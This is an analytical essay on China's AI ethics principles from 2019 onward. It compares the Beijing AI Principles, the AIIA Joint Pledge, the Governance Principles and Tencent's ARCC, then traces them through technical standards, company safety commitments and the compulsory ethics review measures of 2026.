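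Every text except Tencent's ARCC opposes data and platform monopolies. ARCC mainly describes the qualities an AI system should have, so market structure is largely outside its scope, and it also omits jobs and the environment. Tencent's position as one of the country's largest platforms may also partly explain why ARCC doesn't address monopolies.

The committee differs from all three other bodies in only two of these respects, its rights language and its deference to national practice. Both are to be expected from a body writing on behalf of a state.

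### Gal on harmony and Article 10

Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a UN panel on digital cooperation, compared the Beijing AI Principles, the Joint Pledge and the Governance Principles in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. She found that all three largely align with codes from other countries, but picked out two distinctive features. One is "harmony", which she regards as a more holistic view of humans and machines than the human-centred ethics common elsewhere. The other is Article 10 of the Joint Pledge, on ethics review and industry supervision, which she calls unique in China and globally.

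The texts show the alignment, as does *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard checked 36 sets of principles, including several from China, for eight themes. They found fairness in all 36 and privacy in all but one, so the Chinese texts can hardly differ from the rest in whether they include those two themes. But the study did not measure how strong each commitment was, so a promise to keep testing algorithms for discrimination counted the same as a wish for systems to be "as fair as possible". The choice of translation also matters, because the Harvard team cited the China Daily version of the Governance Principles, which uses the term "human rights".

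The word "harmony" is distinctive, but it is hard to find a duty that depends on it, and a developer who followed the Governance Principles without the harmony clause would probably build the same product. Gal reports Zeng's explanation that "optimizing symbiosis" comes from an idea in Chinese philosophy that living things evolve in harmony rather than competition. The academy nevertheless wrote that AI should "serve humanity", and the committee that it should serve human civilisation, which are both human-centred aims. The AIIA did not mention harmony, and its first article is nearly opposite in tone, since it is meant to stop AI from weakening or replacing humanity's position.

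Gal's claim about Article 10 is too strong. Tencent had already suggested an ethics board, and Google and Microsoft had boards of their own. The AIIA's proposal is unusual because it makes ethics review a commitment for a whole industry, covering every AI activity, whereas Tencent offered it as one option for dealing with bias. Gal herself added the most important condition, that the pledge would have to be carried out.

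### MERICS on rights and stability

Rebecca Arcesati, writing for MERICS, is more sceptical. She reads "societal security" as stability on the Party's terms. She also argues that the reference to human rights in the Governance Principles does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and that individual rights come second.

The Chinese wording supports the first part of Arcesati's argument more than she claims, because the committee did not use the term "human rights". The text gives less support to her ranking of security above rights. The committee put security alongside human rights and interests in a single clause, as joint premises, and although security comes first, nothing in the clause gives it priority when the two conflict. Arcesati bases the ranking on the Party's doctrine and on the state's surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. These are good evidence of how the Chinese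 state would settle a conflict, probably better than the wording of any set of principles.

But if the argument relies on context, it applies to the other codes too. The AIIA, which a ministry's think tank leads, wrote "freedom and dignity" into the Joint Pledge, and Tencent put "political security" in the same outline as "rights and freedoms". The gentler language in these texts does not show that the organizations that issued them would, or could, put the individual first.

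Arcesati also tentatively suggests that human-machine harmony may be a way to prepare society for more monitoring through AI. She connects it to the 2017 plan's call to guide public opinion. Little in the principles supports this reading. The idea of harmony also has an academic history. MERICS itself reports that Zeng had earlier led the writing of the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which drew on Chinese philosophy. Officials could still use the phrase for their own purposes.

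### Borrowing, shared drafters or a common source

The shared core is weak evidence of who copied whom, because anyone who had read the foreign codes of 2017 and 2018 could have written it. The Chinese drafters had read them. BAAI's researchers had collected more than 20 proposals, and Zeng told China Daily that some 40 countries and international organisations had published guidelines. Tencent's essay for the World Economic Forum credits the ethics work of the engineers' association IEEE and the Asilomar AI Principles, produced at a 2017 conference of mostly Western researchers. MERICS thinks that parts of the Governance Principles closely resemble EU guidelines. A common international source is therefore the simplest explanation for why the codes share fairness, privacy, transparency and the other core principles.

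The Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles are strikingly close in their rarer ideas, which are better evidence than common ones. One of the academy's principles opposes data and platform monopolies and calls for sharing the benefits of AI and for equal opportunities across regions and industries. The committee's third principle combines the same ideas. Both texts provide for withdrawing data or permission, which the AIIA and Tencent did not mention. Both also end with research into future risks, so that AI will "always" be beneficial.

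Zeng is the obvious link, but he could have carried ideas in either direction between the academy and the committee. The science minister said in May 2019 that the committee was already drafting, so the two texts were in progress at the same time.

The source of the Joint Pledge's wording is harder to determine. The AIIA and the academy released drafts six days apart that both asked for improvements in the "maturity" and "robustness" of AI systems and mentioned the progress of "society and human civilization". Six days was too short for much copying from the published text, but the drafters may have seen each other's work earlier or drawn on the same official phrases. The organisations certainly overlapped. MERICS lists JD.com, which had an executive on the committee, as a member of both the AIIA and the league that endorsed the Beijing principles.

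The Governance Principles came out last, so none of these bodies can have borrowed from the published text. Companies may have borrowed from it afterwards. Xue said in June 2020 that more AI companies had released internal policies based on the principles (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). He thought companies still needed to do more, especially on users' privacy.

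## From principles to standards, company commitments and binding rules

China's standards bodies started turning ethical ideas into technical requirements in 2019, in one case before the Expert Committee had published anything.

### The technical papers of 2019

The National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group, which coordinates China's AI standards, published a report on the ethical risks of AI in April 2019. TC260 summarised it in its own white paper, which CSET translated. The report's two principles were that AI should serve humanity's fundamental interests and that responsibility for developing and applying it should be clear. Responsibility meant transparency in development and, in applications, a match between authority and accountability. These principles are nearly the same as CESI's from 2018, so the standards experts had their own ethical principles two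 months before the Governance Principles came out.

TC260's white paper is far more technical. CESI put it online on 1 November 2019, and TC260 formally released it on 27 December, according to SESEC. Its contributors included Tencent and three endorsers of the Beijing AI Principles: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Even so, the paper's survey of Chinese work on AI ethics covers only the Governance Principles and the working group's report.

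TC260 first described attacks on AI systems. An attacker can make tiny changes to an input so that a model misclassifies it, as when researchers altered a road sign and a detector identified it as a speed limit sign. Attackers can also insert false examples into training data, copy a model by sending it many queries, or break into the software and hardware around it. TC260 then described weaknesses in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, some of which cause harm without an attacker, and treated abuse of AI as a further category. Finally, it considered possible damage to national security, social ethics and personal safety.

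TC260 used these risks to identify properties that a system should have. Bias calls for fairness, black boxes for transparency, flawed algorithms for robustness, and abuse for controllability. It also included privacy and three attributes from ordinary cybersecurity (confidentiality, integrity and availability), for a total of eight. TC260 did not yet have tests for them. It admitted that China had no official security standard for AI itself, and recommended starting with tests of robustness, trustworthiness, privacy protection and datasets.

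This approach revealed problems that the principles had not addressed. The Expert Committee wanted people to be able to withdraw permission to use their data, but TC260 pointed out that companies usually deploy a model after training it, so users can hardly withdraw data that has already been used to train it. TC260 also cited research in which more accurate models were less robust against manipulated inputs, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to gain robustness, or the reverse.

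The passage on "emergence" and "autonomy" in TC260's white paper explains why neural networks are black boxes, though some writers on AI safety cite it as an early official worry about AI that improves itself. "Emergence" means complex behaviour that arises from simple rules and that nobody can trace to a single cause. "Autonomy" means that deep learning can "learn and evolve" from unlabelled data without a programmer stepping in, and TC260 expressly limited the term to today's "weak AI". Elsewhere it warned that systems which keep learning after release may behave unpredictably. These are real safety concerns, but they are quite different from concerns about the superintelligence that BAAI and Tencent had in mind.

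TC260's principles and attributes omit most of what the Expert Committee had written about society, including regional gaps, green development and monopolies, which a laboratory can't test for in a product such as a smart door lock. The white paper discusses job losses, which the committee had not mentioned. It also says that AI should guarantee "human dignity, and basic rights and freedoms", so a general rule for official texts can't explain why the committee left out dignity and freedom in June.

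CAICT published a white paper on AI data security in August 2019, with help from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and NetEase. It compared the data and privacy provisions of several texts, including those from Tencent, Megvii, AIIA and the Expert Committee, and concluded that the codes had limited influence and that society had not yet reached a real consensus. On monopolies, CAICT argued that large companies hoard data and leave start-ups with too little to build on. Its cases include a data dispute between Huawei and Tencent, which had helped with the paper.

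One line in CAICT's recommendations repeats word for word the committee's condition that international norms must fully respect each country's principles and practices. This is much better evidence of borrowing than a shared interest in privacy would be. CAICT also proposed that industry bodies or third parties build platforms to assess the data security of AI products, with agreed methods and indicators.

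National guidelines of August 2020 included ethical standards alongside security and privacy standards (CSET, *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*, 2021). In January 2021 TC260 issued practical guidelines on preventing ethical risks, with separate advice for research, design, deployment and use. SESEC saw these guidelines as a change of direction, because China's earlier AI standards had dealt mainly with technology and its applications.

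### Megvii's code and its ethics committee

Megvii published its own AI code in July 2019, a month after the Governance Principles, and set up a governance committee at the same time. A year later its chief executive, Yin Qi, said the committee had been the first at any Chinese AI company (Xinmin Weekly, 2020). He called conflicts between AI and ethics or law "time bombs" that could destroy a business. He said Megvii had no standards or laws to follow when it brought facial recognition to finance, so it worked out the governance as it developed the technology.

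MERICS found that few Chinese companies had turned their codes into procedures. Megvii looked like an exception, because its ethics committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board after internal investigations and whistleblower reports. But one of the international members Megvii listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything. Outsiders should therefore not treat a committee's existence as evidence of ethics review, although the false listing does not prove that Megvii's committee was idle.

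In a 2020 white paper, Tencent warned that early or excessive regulation could weaken China in international competition, and asked for pilots and a "safe harbour" for AI applications. This was a less favourable view of the law than Jason Si had taken two years earlier. Advisers to Shanghai's AI pilot zone were more eager to implement the national principles. They published nine proposals for doing so, including systems for evaluation and supervision.

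### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021, the Expert Committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which it wrote to set out the Governance Principles in more detail. The committee set six basic requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Another 18 requirements apply to particular activities: five for people who manage AI (including officials who make policy), four for researchers and developers, four for suppliers, and five for users.

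The new text is firmer about human control. People should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system. Humans always bear the final responsibility. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, give them a simple way to opt out, and prepare plans to compensate for losses. Developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms. The committee kept agile governance and its opposition to data and platform monopolies, but it dropped the reference to "more advanced AI" and still did not mention jobs.

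The committee changed both features that had set its 2019 principles apart from the other codes. It now mentioned human rights (*renquan*) and told those who manage AI to protect privacy, freedom and dignity and not to misuse their power. It again called for a broadly accepted governance framework, but dropped the condition about respecting each country's practices, although it did ask people to observe national or regional ethics. The 2019 wording was therefore less of a fixed doctrine than it might seem.

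The committee also told people to put the public interest first, an explicit ranking that the 2019 text lacked. This gives Arcesati's argument that individual rights come second better textual support than she had. The norms have no penalties, so an official who misused AI would face no consequences under them.

### Three rival approaches

By then the committee's parent ministry was one of several bodies trying to shape AI governance. In *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) distinguished three approaches, each backed by a different part of the bureaucracy.

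The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, had the strongest measures. In August 2021 it drafted thirty rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video app. Some concerned propaganda, and others would require companies to explain their algorithms and remedy any harm to users.

CAICT published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with a laboratory at JD.com in July 2021. In November it issued the first certificates for facial recognition systems under a testing programme it ran with the AIIA. This was the closest anyone had come to carrying out Article 11 of the Joint Pledge, under which the industry would learn to measure its principles. Sheehan thought the certificates could either speed up technical progress or become a way for the bureaucracy to extract fees, depending on how rigorous the tests were.

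MOST had the lightest approach. It published ethical guidelines, and from July 2021 it urged universities, laboratories and companies to form review committees and supervise themselves. Sheehan considered this out of step with a government that was becoming more hands-on, and expected the CAC to remain dominant. He also predicted that the approaches would depend on each other, because a rule requiring explanations is of little use until someone can test them.

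### What companies signed in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 the AIIA got 17 companies to put their names to a text, which it had apparently not managed with the Joint Pledge. The list in China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) includes Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Megvii and DeepSeek, the last under the literal translation "DeepQuest". Each promised to:

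- name a person responsible for safety and set up a specialised team
- have experts attack its models in tests before release ("red-teaming")
- protect training data and users' data
- monitor its software and hardware for weaknesses
- disclose what its models can and cannot do
- research the risks of new applications, such as AI agents and robots

These promises are more practical than the 2019 pledge, since whether a company has a safety team is a yes-or-no question. They are also narrower, and omit the earlier promises to reproduce a system's decisions, let humans take over promptly and break platform monopolies. Discrimination appears only as a subject for research. The signatories accept oversight by "all stakeholders", which is about as vague as the earlier "society's supervision", and there is again no penalty for breaking the promises.

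CAICT led the revision, which it launched with Tsinghua University and other institutes in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CAICT highlighted two additions, on international cooperation and on frontier risks. The cooperation clause also covers public education and skills training, which were in the Joint Pledge but not in the 2024 text. Under the clause on frontier risks, companies should assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. Under the earlier version, they were to look for "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the new one omits that phrase and so shifts attention from what advanced AI might do on its own towards its misuse by people.

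CAICT promised to follow up with disclosures and testing. DeepSeek and several other companies had reportedly disclosed that July how they were carrying out the 2024 commitments, though it is unclear whether they did so again in 2026. In a January 2026 report on AI safety in industry, CAICT acknowledged that technical defences were still exploratory and that assessment was getting harder. The report's cover carries the phrase "develop responsible AI", the subtitle of the Governance Principles.

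Tencent now has five "Responsible AI Principles" on its website. Tencent writes that AI should serve humanity, that the company manages risks such as unfair algorithms and misuse, and that it tells users about the limits of its AI. It also reports a system for detecting and handling risks from research to operation, with unspecified "safety red lines". ARCC made no such claims about Tencent's own procedures. But the new text omits the strongest parts of ARCC, the right to challenge a decision and the promise of relief for victims, and no longer mentions AGI or superintelligence.

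### Compulsory ethics review from April 2026

On 3 April 2026, MIIT and nine other government agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which took effect the same day. The measures apply to research and development that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full translation.

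Universities, research institutes, medical institutions, companies and other organisations that do AI work must set up an ethics committee, in line with conditions in the 2023 general ethics review rules. The committee must include experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. But an organisation without a committee can send its projects to an outside service centre instead.

Before a project starts, its leader submits a plan that covers its algorithms, data sources and intended users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to discuss it, or two for a low-risk project. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend the deadline in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the body that made the decision. The committee normally checks an approved project at least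 once a year, and can suspend or end it.

The reviewers work through six criteria, all of which have counterparts in the texts of 2019.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Closest ideas of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have social value, and do its benefits justify its risks? | Governance Principles (1); ARCC (Controllable) |
| Fairness | Are there measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"? | Governance Principles (2); Joint Pledge (Art. 9) |
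| Controllability | Is the system robust, and can users intervene in it? | Governance Principles (5); Joint Pledge (Art. 5) |
| Transparency | Does the developer disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? | Governance Principles (5); ARCC (Comprehensible) |
| Accountability | Do logs allow others to trace data, algorithms and models at each stage? | Governance Principles (5, 6); Joint Pledge (Arts. 6, 8) |
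| Privacy | Is protection sufficient from collection to use? | All four codes |

Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk. The government organises these reviews and has 30 days to respond. TC260 had recommended a catalogue of highly dangerous AI risks in 2019, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019). The 2023 rules, which already listed similar kinds of high-risk research, are the more direct model.

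The experts may review fewer projects than the list suggests, because a project can skip their review if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided those rules include ethical requirements. The CAC's system could therefore replace expert review for many chatbots and news apps, which is roughly what one would expect from Sheehan's ranking of the three approaches.

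He would have found it harder to predict that MOST's committees, the mildest of the three ideas, would become compulsory, with MIIT in charge of them for AI. MOST still coordinates science ethics overall. The measures set no fines of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so any punishment for skipping a review depends on whether one of those laws covers the case. Geopolitechs describes a compulsory human override for the algorithms that direct delivery riders and drivers, but under the translated articles, reviewers only have to ask about measures against "algorithmic exploitation".

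### Did Article 10 become law?

The AIIA promised ethics review and industry supervision in Article 10 of its pledge. Seven years later, the ministry behind its secretariat made ethics review compulsory, but the text of the measures suggests that they derive from science law and policy rather than from the pledge. Their first article cites the law on scientific and technological progress, the government's 2022 opinions on science ethics and the 2023 review rules. The measures take the duties of committee members, the follow-up checks and the expert procedure from the 2023 rules, which they cite by article number. Those rules also cover the life sciences, where ethics committees are much older than any AI code.

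The measures' list of principles supports the same conclusion. The first five of its seven principles match those of the 2022 opinions, in the same order: human well-being, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. Respect for life is a natural principle for medicine, and none of the 2019 codes had listed it separately. The measures add the last two, privacy and controllability, for AI. An official could have written all this without ever reading the Joint Pledge. CAICT may have brought some of the alliance's thinking into the ministry, but the resemblance alone is not enough to establish that.

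The Expert Committee's more political ideas reappeared in a non-binding text. On 19 May 2026, TC260 published ethical guidelines for AI applications with nine principles, according to SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). Seven match the list in the April measures, in the same order. The other two are agile governance and inclusive sharing, which includes "rejecting monopolies". Both were among the committee's eight principles in 2019, and neither is among the criteria a reviewer can use to refuse a project.

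Voluntary and binding texts appeared together again in July 2026. The National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security reported in its weekly bulletin that interim rules on AI services that imitate human interaction had taken effect, and that a new self-discipline pledge covered how AI agents handle personal information. TC260's white paper had raised a related concern in 2019, that companion robots might be so considerate and obedient that people would feel less need for one another.
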